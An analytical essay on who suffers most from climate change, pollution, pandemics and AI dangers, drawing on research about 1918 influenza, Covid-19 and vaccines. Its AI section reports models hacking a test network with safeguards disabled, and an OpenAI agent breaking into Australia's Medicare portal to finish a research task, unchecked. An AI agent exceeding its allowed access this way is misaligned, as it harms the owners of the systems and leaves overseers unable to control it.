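Chakrabarty (2016), in *Whose Anthropocene?*, conceded that the effects of climate change fall more heavily on poor countries, and on the poor in rich countries, "for now and in the immediate future". By "no lifeboats" he had meant that the rich could not escape the crisis altogether. They and their grandchildren will also have to live with more floods, storms and droughts. If the climate passed a tipping point and the human population collapsed, the poor would suffer much more, but the rich would lose the cheap labor their wealth depends on.

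He found it ironic that his critics, most of whom were on the left, shared an assumption with rich people who expect to buy their way out of the problem: that only the poor would suffer. If that were true, he argued, rich nations would act on global warming only if the poor were strong enough to force them, because rich nations "were never known for their altruism". He thought it more promising to appeal to the self-interest of the rich by pointing out that they and their descendants are also in danger.

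This is a good argument about persuasion, but it isn't evidence that the rich are in danger, and the critics could still be right that they mostly aren't. Self-interest also motivates the rich only in proportion to what they expect to lose. A rich country might expect warming to cost it 2 percent of its income, and be able to prevent most of that loss by spending half a percent on sea walls and air conditioning. It would then have a selfish reason to build the walls, but a much weaker one to cut emissions for the benefit of other countries. Mississippi was in a similar position with the turbines, since it suffered some of the harm, but not enough to make prevention worth the cost.

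Chakrabarty's critics have a weaker case about the long run. Sea walls and insurance work when most harvests succeed and most insurers stay solvent, and the critics' examples all come from times when those conditions held. Neither side can cite a case of the runaway warming Chakrabarty had in mind, because no human society has lived through it.

### Deaths, adaptation and recovery

The evidence on warming so far favors the critics. The UN climate panel's 2022 report on climate impacts concluded that between 2010 and 2020, the death rate from floods, droughts and storms was 15 times as high in highly vulnerable regions as in regions with very low vulnerability. The panel treats poverty, weak government, conflict and other problems as sources of vulnerability. The comparison doesn't show how much of the difference comes from poverty and how much from worse weather.

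*Valuing the Global Mortality Consequences of Climate Change* (Carleton, Jina and colleagues, 2022) used death records from 40 countries to estimate how many more people die on very hot and very cold days. Both raise the number of deaths, especially among the old, but they kill fewer people in richer places. Hot days also kill fewer people in places that are used to heat. The paper used these patterns to project deaths for the rest of the world and for the end of the century.

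Protection costs money too, and nobody keeps a full record of what people spend on it. Carleton and colleagues inferred the amount from the protection people forgo. If two cities are equally rich and the hotter one has fewer deaths on a hot day, residents of the cooler one could presumably protect themselves as well but don't find it worth the expense. The number of deaths they could prevent but don't gives a rough idea of that expense. Counting both deaths and spending on protection, Carleton and colleagues put the cost of the added risk of death at about 3.2 percent of the world's income in 2100 if emissions stay high.

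That average combines gains in some places with losses in others. Places that are now cold, many of them rich, would benefit because fewer people would die of cold. Hot, poor places would lose the most. In rich places that do get dangerously hot, much of the harm would be the expense of things like air conditioning, while in poor places more of it would be deaths. That expense is a real burden for a rich country, but a lighter one than having to choose between cooling hospitals and feeding schoolchildren, as a poor country might.

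High emissions now look less likely than they once did, so 3.2 percent may be too high. Lower emissions would reduce the loss but would not obviously change who bears it, because hot, poor places would still be hot and, unless their economies grew quickly, still poor.

Unequal harm continues after a disaster is over, even within one rich country. In *Damages Done*, Howell and Elliott (2019) tracked the wealth of American families from 1999 to 2013 and compared it with the damage from natural hazards in their counties. After adjusting for other differences, they found that white families gained about $26,000 on average in counties with little damage and about $126,000 in counties with at least $10 billion of damage. Black families gained about $19,000 where there was little damage and lost about $27,000 where there was a lot. Wealth gaps also widened between homeowners and renters, and between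 people with more and less education.

The researchers measured damage by county, so some of the families who were better off after a disaster may have lost nothing themselves and then benefited as money for rebuilding came in. An owner with good insurance can get a better house than the one the storm destroyed, while a tenant may lose a home and a job and then face a higher rent. Among counties with the same amount of damage, wealth became more unequal in those that received more federal aid, apparently because of how the government distributed the money. The study can't establish what caused this pattern, but it suggests that the same storm does not affect neighbors equally.

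### Why the harm was unequal

Pollution and climate change hurt the disadvantaged more, partly because they build up slowly, are worse in some places than in others, and are dangers people can buy protection from. AI dangers vary widely in how much they share these features.

When harm develops slowly, people have time to use their advantages. A family that can afford to move has years to leave a street with dirty air or a coast that keeps flooding, and the buyer of its house is likely to have fewer choices. The gas at Bhopal spread in a single night, but it still killed mainly poor people because their homes had been near the plant for years. A sudden disaster can therefore be as unequal as a slow one if people already know roughly where it will strike. The harm would be spread more equally if nobody had known to avoid the place.

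When pollution varies from place to place, people with money can move somewhere cleaner. This is why exposure to nitrogen dioxide is more unequal among Americans than exposure to fine particles, and why office workers in New Delhi, where the whole city was filthy, got little protection from their salaries. Carbon dioxide levels are the same everywhere, but the heat, floods and fires that the gas causes are worse in some places than in others. Variation doesn't always favor the rich, however. The world's poorest people breathe somewhat better air than people who earn a little more, because their countries have little industry.

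Wealth matters most for protection that a household can buy for itself, such as air conditioning, insurance or a house on a hill. Clean outdoor air requires a government to set and enforce limits, so it also depends on political power, and here Black Americans have fared worse than their incomes alone would suggest. Government limits can protect people who could never have paid for protection themselves, as the fall in American particle pollution did. But that protection stops at national borders, and much of the argument over compensation for climate damage is about people outside them.

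Severe warming could weaken all three conditions. If harvests failed on several continents in the same year, people would have little time to prepare and few places to move to, and insurance could not replace the lost grain. This is the kind of crisis Chakrabarty had in mind, and it would frighten the rich much more than a drought in one country does. Even so, the first effect would be a steep rise in food prices, and people who already spend most of their income on food would go hungry first.

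## Who dies in pandemics

Pandemics seem to threaten rich and poor alike. Few people can avoid others for long, and hardly anyone is immune to a new virus. In 1918 the king of Spain caught influenza, and Prince Erik of Sweden died of it at 29. In March 2020 the singer Madonna called Covid-19 "the great equalizer" in an Instagram post, as Mamelund, Shelley-Egan and Rogeberg recount in *The association between socioeconomic status and pandemic influenza* (2021).

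This makes pandemics a hard test for both sides. If money protects people even from a contagious disease, it may also protect them from some AI dangers that seem to threaten everyone, such as a disease engineered with AI. But if rich people died about as often as poor people, the record of floods and dirty air would be a poor guide to dangers that spread from person to person.

### Influenza in 1918

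The influenza pandemic that began in 1918 killed perhaps 50 to 100 million people, though some estimates are lower. In *Estimation of potential global pandemic influenza mortality*, Murray, Lopez and colleagues (2006) collected reasonably complete death records from 27 countries, 24 American states and 9 Indian provinces. They counted excess deaths, meaning deaths beyond the number expected in ordinary years, which include influenza deaths that doctors attributed to other causes.

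Wisconsin lost 0.25 percent of its population, while the Central Provinces and Berar in India lost 7.8 percent, a death rate 31 times as high. Differences in income per head explained about half of the variation in death rates between places. Where income was 10 percent higher, the death rate tended to be 9 to 10 percent lower, so a place twice as rich as another typically had about half its death rate. Latitude made no significant difference.

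Murray and colleagues then estimated what a similar virus would have done in 2004. They projected 62 million deaths, 96 percent of them in developing countries. Their figure for the United States was 297,000, although the American health department expected 1.9 million deaths from such a pandemic.

Two specialists doubted that rich countries would have so few deaths, according to CIDRAP News' *1918-like pandemic now would kill 62 million* (2006). Michael Osterholm, an epidemiologist at the University of Minnesota, pointed out that rich countries have almost no spare hospital beds and import most of their medicines. He thought people in poorer countries might cope better with food shortages because more of them can farm. Neil Ferguson of Imperial College London called the projection for the developed world "perhaps a rather optimistic conclusion". The projection is less secure than the historical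 finding because it applies a pattern from 1918 to countries that had since become much richer.

Death registers can also be badly wrong. Japan's suggest that the 1918–19 influenza pandemic killed between 0.47 and 0.88 percent of its people. *Deaths Associated with Influenza Pandemic of 1918–19, Japan* (Chandra 2013) uses population counts instead and estimates a loss of more than 3.6 percent. Poor countries usually keep worse records than rich ones, so undercounts like this are more likely to understate the gap in death rates between them than to exaggerate it.

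Comparing countries doesn't show whether the poor died more often than their richer neighbors. In *An egalitarian disease?*, Mamelund (2004) studied this question for the 1918 flu in Kristiania, now Oslo. Many historians had described the flu as socially neutral, partly because it killed so many strong young adults. Mamelund linked death certificates to two censuses in a rich parish, Frogner, and a poor one, Grønland-Wexels. In Frogner, 57 percent of people had a bathroom at home, compared with fewer than 2 percent in Grønland-Wexels, where homes averaged more than two people per room.

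Mamelund attributed 81 deaths to the pandemic among about 21,800 people in the rich parish of Frogner (3.7 per thousand), and 169 among about 25,100 in the poor parish of Grønland-Wexels (6.7 per thousand). After adjusting for age, sex and marital status, he found that the middle and upper classes were about 30 percent less likely to die than the working class.

Much of this difference disappeared once he also accounted for parish, and the remaining differences between classes within each parish were too small to be statistically significant. The parishes were so segregated that the study can't easily separate the effect of a person's job from the effect of their neighborhood. It also rests on only 250 deaths, some of which would have happened in an ordinary influenza season. But it is good evidence that the risk of dying from the disease differed between social groups in Kristiania, whether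 because of class or neighborhood.

Mamelund suggests that richer people died less often because they were better fed and had healthier lungs to begin with. Tuberculosis, which made influenza more dangerous, killed 2.9 people per thousand in Grønland during the war and 0.8 in Frogner. A laborer without savings might also have kept working while ill, or returned too soon, and then developed pneumonia. Better medical treatment probably doesn't explain the difference, because doctors had no effective vaccine or antiviral drug, and hospital patients did not seem to survive more often than people nursed at home by their families.

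### Catching influenza and dying of it

Mamelund thinks many historians called the disease classless because they paid too little attention to the difference between catching it and dying of it. Several surveys from the time found only a modest link between poverty and illness, but a stronger one between poverty and death among people who fell ill.

In one of these surveys, nurses interviewed households in the Norwegian city of Bergen about three waves of influenza. Mamelund (2018), in *1918 pandemic morbidity*, reanalyzed the results for 10,633 people, using apartment size as a sign of wealth. In the summer of 1918, 29 percent of people in one- and two-room apartments fell ill, compared with 20 percent of those in larger ones. In the fall the order reversed, and about 16 percent of those still at risk in the small apartments fell ill, compared with 19 percent in the large ones. Over all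 three waves the gap was only four percentage points, with 47 percent ill in the small apartments and 43 percent in the large ones.

The reversal in the fall is statistically weak but has a plausible explanation. Richer families could afford to leave the city for the summer, so fewer of them may have caught the virus in the milder summer wave and become immune before the deadlier fall wave.

Something similar may have happened in the United States. According to *Race and 1918 Influenza Pandemic in the United States*, 1918 was the only year of the twentieth century in which influenza killed Black Americans at a lower rate than white Americans. One hypothesis is that crowded housing and poor working conditions had exposed more Black people to the earlier, milder waves, but no one has confirmed it. It doesn't fit everywhere, since a survey of nine American cities found that the poor fell ill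 more often in the fall too.

*Social Class and Excess Mortality in Sweden During the 1918 Influenza Pandemic* covers everyone in the country aged 30 to 59. Low-skilled workers had the highest excess mortality, higher even than unskilled workers, according to the review *Health disparities in past influenza pandemics*. Deaths in Sweden therefore also did not fall steadily from the bottom of society to the top.

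Mamelund, Shelley-Egan and Rogeberg combined 46 estimates from 35 studies of the 1918 and 2009 influenza pandemics. On average, the odds of a bad outcome, such as infection, a hospital stay or death, were 1.4 times as high for people of the lowest socioeconomic status as for those of the highest. The gap was about the same in both pandemics, even though doctors could do much more for their patients in 2009. The few studies limited to hospital patients found no significant link between status and who went on to intensive care or died. This suggests that much of the inequality arises before patients reach a hospital, though the studies varied widely.

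### Who could stay at home

Covid-19 is much more dangerous to old people than to young ones, so families and governments had a strong reason to keep it away from the old. Rich countries did this better. Levin, Owusu-Boaitey and colleagues used antibody surveys from many countries to compare who had caught the virus. In developing countries, old people had caught it about as often as young people, while in rich countries they had caught it less often.

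Quartz's *Covid was twice as deadly in poor countries* gives some of the likely reasons for the difference. In poorer countries more grandparents live with their children and grandchildren, and fewer people can work from home. More than a billion people live in slums, most of them in developing countries. A street trader who stays home earns nothing, and if he goes out to work, his mother may not have a separate room where she can keep away from him.

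Within rich countries, people's jobs and homes also affected their chances of dying. Among people aged 25 to 64 in Sweden, those with little education were 4.5 times as likely to die of Covid-19 as the better educated, according to *The impact of the COVID-19 pandemic on mortality in Sweden*. They were already 3.3 times as likely to die of other causes, so the virus somewhat widened an existing gap. Among the elderly, the gap was smaller and about the same for Covid-19 as for other causes.

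The figure of 4.5 compares two fairly small risks, because few people of working age who caught the virus died of it. Rickards and Kilpatrick estimate in *Age-specific SARS-CoV-2 infection fatality rates* (2023) that in New York City in the spring of 2020, the virus killed 0.06 percent of infected people aged 18 to 45 and 4.7 percent of those over 75. The older group's risk was nearly 80 times as high, so a poorly educated Swede of 40 was in much less danger than a well-educated one of 80.

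### Why raw death counts mislead

In the first months, Covid-19 seemed to be mainly a disease of rich countries. At one point they accounted for almost 90 percent of the world's reported deaths, and an article in The Lancet described a reversal of the usual pattern. This impression came partly from where the virus spread first and partly from two faults in the comparison.

Reported Covid-19 deaths understate the toll in poor countries, many of which don't register most deaths, let alone test the dead for a virus. Brookings' *COVID-19 is a developing country pandemic* used The Economist's estimates of excess deaths in every country up to May 2021. These were almost the same as reported Covid-19 deaths in high-income countries, but 12 times as high in lower-middle-income countries such as India and 35 times as high in low-income countries. Using the estimates instead of reported deaths raises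 developing countries' share of the world's deaths from 55 percent to 86 percent. The estimates are uncertain because The Economist used a statistical model to fill in the many countries without usable records. Its range for the worldwide total was 7 to 13 million deaths.

Comparing death counts can also mislead because poor countries have younger populations. Suppose a virus infects 10,000 people in a rich country, 2,000 of them old, and 10,000 in a poor country, 500 of them old. It kills 2 percent of the old and 0.05 percent of the young in the rich country, and 4 percent of the old and 0.1 percent of the young in the poor one. The rich country has 44 deaths and the poor one about 30. The poor country looks safer, although infected people in each age group are twice as likely to die there.

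Age differences between regions are large enough to affect how deadly a pandemic is in each. *Predicted COVID-19 fatality rates* (Ghisolfi, Almås and colleagues, 2020) calculates how deadly the virus would be in each region if only age, sex and existing illness mattered. The predicted death rate ranged from 0.11 percent of infected people in Western Sub-Saharan Africa to 1.07 percent in the rich countries of Asia and the Pacific.

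Levin and colleagues found that an infection was about twice as likely to kill someone in a developing country as someone of the same age in a high-income one. The ratio was 1.7 for people over 60 and 2.7 for 20-year-olds. Across whole populations, though, the virus killed about the same share of infected people in both groups of countries, because the poorer populations were younger, which roughly offset their worse medical care and the higher infection rates among their old people.

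Brookings estimated that developing countries would have had 69 percent of the deaths if people of the same age had faced the same risks everywhere. Their actual share was about 86 percent, so relative to rich countries, they had almost three times as many deaths as expected from age alone. This ratio includes both a higher chance of catching the virus and a higher chance of dying from it.

### Rich places with many deaths

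Wealth did not reliably keep deaths down in the first year. People under 65 who caught the virus in New York City in the spring of 2020 were more likely to die than infected people of the same ages in most other places Rickards and Kilpatrick examined. The city is rich but very unequal, and they found that fatality rates varied with inequality as well as income.

Covid-19 death rates also differed widely among similarly rich countries, which income can't explain. By late 2020, Sweden's recorded death rate was 4 to 10 times that of the other Nordic countries, according to *How did Sweden Fail the Pandemic?*, though it was lower than Spain's or Britain's.

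Some of the difference was a matter of timing. *Sweden’s excess mortality in 2020–2022 and reporting in the media* (Lindström, 2024) reports 11,897 excess deaths in Sweden over three years and 6,089 in Norway, which has about half as many people. The two countries therefore had similar losses per head, although the deaths were spread very differently over the three years.

### Who got the vaccines

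Health workers gave the first Covid-19 vaccine outside a trial on December 8, 2020. By October 2021, high- and upper-middle-income countries had given more than 100 doses per 100 people, while low-income countries had given 3.6. COVAX, an international program for sharing vaccines, had aimed to cover 20 percent of people in poorer countries by the end of that year. It ran short partly because rich countries had bought so much of the supply and manufacturers had not delivered what they promised. Some people also refused the vaccine, so the shortage explains only part of the difference.

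In *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination*, Watson, Barnsley and colleagues (2022) modeled the epidemic with and without vaccines in 185 countries and territories, excluding China. They estimate that vaccines prevented 19.8 million deaths in a year. The table shows their results up to December 8, 2021, with excess deaths counted from the start of the pandemic and converted here into rates.

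| Countries by income | Fully vaccinated | Excess deaths per 10,000 people | Deaths prevented per 10,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 69% | 21 | 66 |
| Upper-middle | 50% | 41 | 37 |
| Lower-middle | 30% | 29 | 22 |
| Low | 4% | 16 | 3 |

The poorest countries had the lowest death rate and the middle-income countries the highest, much as with hazardous air. Differences in age explain a good deal of this pattern. The share of deaths that vaccines prevented, shown in the last column, follows income more closely. Vaccines prevented about three-quarters of the deaths that high-income countries would otherwise have had by that date, but only one in seven in low-income countries.

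The model's estimate of the benefit to rich countries is probably too high. Watson and colleagues assumed that the virus would have spread just as freely without vaccines, but many rich countries lifted restrictions because people were vaccinated. Without vaccines, governments would probably have kept schools and restaurants closed for longer, and some of the 66 people per 10,000 would have survived anyway.

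Estimates of how many people died because vaccines were shared unequally depend on what counts as a fair share. Watson and colleagues calculate that meeting COVAX's target would have saved another 156,900 lives. Meeting the World Health Organization's target of vaccinating 40 percent of people in every country would have saved 599,300, about 5 percent of the people who died that year. In low-income countries, meeting the WHO target would have more than doubled the number of lives vaccines saved.

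*Estimating the impact of COVID-19 vaccine inequities* (Gozzi, Chinazzi and colleagues, 2023) models what would have happened in 20 low- and lower-middle-income countries if each had vaccinated people as fast as the United States did. The model suggests that this would have prevented between 54 and 94 percent of the deaths in the year to October 2021, including about 149,000 in Indonesia. Starting on the same day as the United States, with no extra doses, would have prevented between 6 and 50 percent. An earlier start would have helped most in countries like Morocco, which had many doses compared with the rest of the group, and less in Angola and Zambia, which had few doses to bring forward.

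### What money bought

Richer people could more easily keep away from others, but this mostly delayed infection. Delay was valuable in 2020 because a vaccine was coming. The families who left Bergen in the summer of 1918 had no vaccine to wait for, and may have been worse off for missing the first wave.

It is hard to tell how much treatment mattered. The twofold gap in Covid-19 fatality between people of the same age in rich and poor countries must be partly due to differences in access to hospitals, oxygen and drugs, but it also reflects people's health before they fell ill. The gap between the two parishes in Kristiania was nearly as large, at a time when treatment did almost nothing. Good food, healthy lungs and uncrowded homes seem to have protected people in both pandemics, but people who lack them can't get them quickly when an outbreak begins.

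Until December 2020, no one could buy immunity to the new coronavirus, and this affected the number of deaths in that first year more than anything money could buy. This is why hospitals filled up in New York, and why old people in rich countries were in far more danger than young people in poor ones. Once there was a vaccine, money could buy immunity, and early doses saved more lives in rich countries than the virus had taken there since the pandemic began.

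The gap between rich and poor was therefore widest when a remedy existed but was still scarce. If a virus had no vaccine, rich countries would lack the largest advantage they had against Covid-19. The virus might still kill poor people at a higher rate, since there was no vaccine in 1918 and the death rate in central India was 31 times Wisconsin's.

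## Which AI dangers wealth and power can protect against

Floods, dirty air and epidemics have hurt poor people most when richer people could get out of the way in time or pay for protection. Time to escape, money for protection and the means to recover will matter for AI dangers too. Unlike a flood, a hacker or an air force using AI chooses its victims, and may prefer rich or powerful ones. Dangers that work through technology are also worse for people who rely on that technology, who tend to live in richer places.

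There is more evidence for some of these dangers than for others. AI has already broken into a government computer system and helped an army plan air strikes, but nobody is known to have used it to cause an epidemic.

### Cyberattacks

The best recent evidence on AI hacking comes from Zero Energy, a simulated company network built by the British government's AI Security Institute to test AI models. The institute had planted a weak route for the model to find in its earlier networks, but it did not plant one in Zero Energy. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that these two OpenAI models broke in on every run they completed, without human help. Eight months earlier, the institute had reported that the first model to beat a much easier network did so in only 3 of 10 attempts.

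Zero Energy took five months to design, build and secure, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours to break in, at a cost of $168. Its fastest run took a little over five hours and cost about $50.

Such low prices could make many more victims worth attacking, including poorer ones that criminals used to ignore. Suppose that breaking into an office network used to take a skilled team costing $20,000. Criminals would attack only organizations that could pay a larger ransom than that. If AI cuts the cost to a few hundred dollars, a dental practice or a village school becomes worth attacking.

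Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) cautions that the institute had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start, and no security team was watching the network. A large bank can pay people to watch its network day and night, while a dental practice can't, so the test shows little about how well money protects against AI hackers. It is a better guide to the danger for organizations without a security team.

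A case in Australia shows that a rich government's defenses can fail too. On June 19, 2026, an OpenAI agent that had been asked to research medical spending hacked into a statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents tabled in parliament to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI had recorded the breach internally by August 12, after reviewing billions of past agent runs. It emailed the responsible agency's inbox for public tips on September 10, and nobody there read the email for almost 36 hours. The agency has a round-the-clock security center but apparently learned of the breach only from OpenAI.

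SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) reports that OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records, and that the prime minister said no personal information was believed to have been accessed. Hollingworth's *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* (2026) reports that three other government systems may have been compromised. Medicare covers rich and poor Australians, so a theft of its patient records could expose nearly everyone, but the consequences would differ. For example, a worker in an insecure job has more to fear from an employer learning of an illness than a retired judge does.

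The agent turned to Medicare only after failing to get medical data from another government institute. An attacker who wants something that several organizations hold will probably take it from the least protected one. Better security at one organization can therefore shift the danger to others that are less protected.

Rich countries have more to lose from cyberattacks because they run more of their hospitals, payments and power supplies through computers. But poor people can be vulnerable too. Many Kenyans keep their money in mobile phone accounts, and a family with all its savings in one account could lose them in a single attack.

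Rich countries also have better defenses. The UK government's *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes officials testing the most advanced AI models for protecting the public sector. In a similar trial, the AI Security Institute spent two weeks using such models to search its own research platform for mistakes, and fixed several real ones. After the Zero Energy result, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organizations to expose less of their systems to the internet and install security fixes within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*. Many small organizations and poorer governments don't have the staff to follow this advice, even though it is free.

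Access to the strongest security models is also unequal. Anthropic explained in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) that the public version of its best model has strong cybersecurity safeguards, while organizations that work in cybersecurity can apply for the other version, Mythos. Keeping Mythos away from criminals protects everyone for a while, but only the organizations Anthropic admits can use it to find and repair their own weaknesses first.

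Their head start may be short. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that models anyone can download are four to seven months behind closed models at hacking, down from six to ten, and that the downloadable models' safeguards are easy to bypass. The AI Security Institute measured the gap and cautions that it may not hold for the latest advances. If it holds, a hospital that was never admitted could face attackers with tools as capable as the closed models about half a year later.

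The people most at risk from AI hacking are probably those between the richest and the poorest, in places that have put their money and records online but can't pay anyone to guard them. Air pollution follows a similar pattern and is worst in middle-income countries. The claim about hacking is an inference, because the direct evidence comes from Britain and Australia, which are both rich. Rich countries will probably lose the most money, but people with no insurance and no second account will lose the most relative to their income.

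### Engineered disease

Expectations about an epidemic made with AI are inferences, mostly from Covid-19 and the influenza of 1918. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) describes a direct path to harm from biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, in which someone uses an AI model's dangerous knowledge to make and release an agent that injures or kills many people. Chin classes the harm as mainly confined to those directly involved. This may be true of a chemical attack on one building, but a contagious disease would spread far beyond its first victims.

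Poor countries often have incomplete death records, so an outbreak of such a disease could grow there for weeks before anyone recognized it. Rich countries have more laboratories and would probably notice sooner. But an early warning protects people only if their government acts on it. In 2020, many rich countries had weeks of warning and still ended up with full hospitals.

The ability to make vaccines matters as well as the money to buy them. India, a lower-middle-income country, was the main early supplier to COVAX, but stopped exporting doses in the spring of 2021, when its own epidemic surged. Any government with a vaccine factory would face pressure to do the same, so countries with neither factories nor money would wait longest. AI might help scientists design a vaccine faster, which would save lives everywhere. But the period when only some countries have a vaccine would also start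 sooner, and in the Covid-19 pandemic the gap between rich and poor was widest during that period.

Rich countries have many more hospital beds and trained staff per person, but few of those beds are empty, and a fast epidemic would fill them soon. If one country had four times as many free beds per person as its neighbor, and cases doubled every five days in both, it would run out of beds only ten days later. Its advantage would last much longer if it could also slow the spread, for example because more of its people could work from home. Working from home requires a good internet connection, so in this case dependence on technology would protect people.

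A designed pathogen could differ from a natural one in ways that affect who dies. It would start spreading wherever the attacker released it, which might be a rich country's capital. It might resist existing drugs and vaccines, making stockpiles of them useless. It might also kill young adults, as the 1918 influenza did, which would take away the advantage that poor countries had against Covid-19 because their populations were young.

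The benefit of better medical care would also depend on how deadly the disease was. Among people of the same age, Covid-19 was about twice as deadly in poorer countries as in richer ones, but that ratio can't hold for a very deadly disease. If a disease killed 80 percent of patients in the best hospitals, it could kill at most 100 percent elsewhere, which is only 1.25 times the share. Treatment would then make little difference, and survival would depend on avoiding infection until a vaccine arrived.

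An engineered epidemic would probably reach rich people about as early as poor people, or earlier if an attacker targeted the rich. In most such epidemics, poor people would still be more likely to die. The gap in death rates would be smallest for a very deadly disease that spread everywhere before anyone had a vaccine.

### Military AI and the school in Minab

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, a missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school for girls in the southern city of Minab. The attack killed 156 civilians, including 120 children, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). Iranian state media reported 168 deaths. The US government has not formally accepted responsibility, though American officials have told reporters that US forces were involved.

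The US military was using the Maven Smart System, software from the company Palantir that combines satellite pictures, radar and other intelligence, suggests targets and helps plan strikes. With its help, American and Israeli forces hit more than 1,000 targets within 24 hours.

People disagree about AI's part in the attack on the school. In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, Albergotti (2026) cites former military officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign to argue that human analysts put a Revolutionary Guard compound on a target list well before the war and overlooked the school there. The Air Force Times reports that the school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base and had once been inside its perimeter, but that a wall had separated them since at least 2016. The school also had its own website. Albergotti thinks AI would have been unlikely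 to make this mistake, because it can compare old and new satellite pictures and search far more public information than an analyst can.

Later reports attributed a larger role in the strike to AI. Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) describes an unreleased Pentagon review that reportedly attributes the strike to outdated intelligence, cuts to staff who work to prevent civilian harm, and reliance on Palantir's system. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* adds that an analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier, but others missed the note.

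These accounts could all be true. An analyst could have left the school out of a database, Maven could have passed on the error, and a person could have approved the strike, as the retired general David Petraeus believes. The Pentagon's findings might show how much each contributed, but the Pentagon had not released them by late November.

AI's clearest effect was to speed up the bombing. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that operators have very little time to check whether a target is military. More accurate AI might not make up for this. If it halved the share of strikes that hit civilians by mistake but tripled the number of strikes, such mistakes would rise by 50%. After Minab, the US military tightened its procedures and began using more AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *Targeting Overhaul*. These changes could help if officers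 act on the warnings and don't use the time saved to hit more targets.

Most of the people who have lived under American AI-assisted strikes are in the Middle East, in countries that could not bomb American cities in return. On one night in February 2024, according to Airwars, which monitors civilian harm in wars, the United States hit more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. These were the first individual strikes for which the US military publicly said AI had helped identify the targets.

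A person's safety from such weapons therefore depends mainly on their government's air defenses, missiles and allies. Money gives a family some choice about where to live and whether to leave the country, but a rich Iranian who stayed had little more protection from a missile than a poor neighbor. It isn't clear whether the girls in Minab came from poor families, but their school's location mattered far more than their parents' income.

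Power can also make someone a target. The same day's bombardment killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Albergotti reports that the US military mostly uses AI to find unknown or moving targets, such as Nicolás Maduro, the Venezuelan president it captured. The people an army most wants to find are rarely poor, but they usually have guards and bunkers that people living nearby lack.

The families in Minab have had little chance of redress. Experts commissioned by the UN Human Rights Council concluded that the missile had hit the building it was aimed at, found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed a war crime, and called for reparations. Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* notes that their report is not legally binding, and the State Department said it gave the findings no credibility.

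The strikes are direct evidence that the harm from military AI has fallen mainly on people in countries that can't deter the attacker. They are weak evidence about the role of income, since Iran is not among the world's poorest countries. The pattern may change as AI weapons get cheaper, because a small group with a few hundred drones would have many targets in a rich city.

### Losing control of some systems

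People could lose control of some AI systems, suffer badly and then shut the systems down. In the Medicare breach, a tiny example of losing control, OpenAI's agent broke into a government computer to complete a harmless task, and nobody stopped it. The breach seems to have hurt no one, so it is evidence that people can lose control of an agent, but not evidence of who would suffer in a larger failure.

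A larger failure would hurt people through the services AI ran. Chin points out that in complex, closely connected systems, small faults can combine into a disaster even when each part works as intended. A minor interruption to a global supply chain with no slack could cause one failure after another until the whole chain stopped.

If the AI agents managing a city's payments, deliveries and power grid started to ignore instructions, engineers might have to switch them off for two weeks. The city would be more exposed than a farming district, but its residents wouldn't all depend on these services equally. A patient on home oxygen might die within hours of a power cut. A mother who gets her welfare payment on a card each week couldn't buy food once the card stopped working, and a man in a wheelchair on the tenth floor couldn't leave without an elevator. A richer family might have a full pantry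 and a car to drive to relatives in the countryside.

People can also depend on AI without using it. A poor country with few computers may import its grain, fuel and medicines through foreign ports and banks that AI helps to run. Two weeks of disruption might do little harm if the country's warehouses were full, but six months could cause hunger, starting with the poorest families. Farmers who eat what they grow would be safer, unless they needed imported fertilizer for the next harvest.

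Recovery would depend partly on whether anyone remembered how to do the work without AI. A bank that had dismissed its clerks ten years earlier couldn't easily rehire them. A country too poor to automate its hospitals and tax offices might have them running again sooner, although it would have less money for repairs.

Money would be much less useful if AI systems held lasting control of a power grid or an army, because the people the rich pay for help would no longer control what the rich need. In a shorter failure, the richest places would probably face the most disruption, and within them the sick, the disabled and people without savings would suffer most. This is inference, because no one has lived through a failure on that scale.

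### The four dangers compared

| | Cyberattacks | Engineered disease | Military AI | Partial loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How fast it arrives | Within hours, though victims may notice months later | Over weeks or months | Within minutes once a war has begun | Suddenly or over years |
| Whether people can buy protection | Large organizations can, households only partly | They can buy distance at first and vaccines later | Governments can, households hardly | Supplies and backups help in a short failure |
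| Whether attackers choose their targets | Yes, by likely profit and ease | Only the first victims | Yes, including powerful people | Not in an accident, but a hostile AI might |
| Whether dependence on technology raises exposure | Yes, strongly | Mostly no, and it helps people stay at home | Only slightly for civilians | Yes, strongly |
| Who recovers best | Those with insurance, backups and spare savings | Countries with vaccines and people with savings | People whose governments can rebuild or demand compensation | Places that can still work without AI, and people with reserves |
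| Who probably suffers most | People who are online but poorly defended | Poor people, less so if the disease is extremely deadly | People in countries that can't deter an attack | Sick, disabled and poor people in automated places, and countries that import their food |
| Evidence | Direct on what AI can do, inferred on who suffers | Inferred from earlier epidemics | Direct on which countries are hit, weak on income | Almost all inferred |

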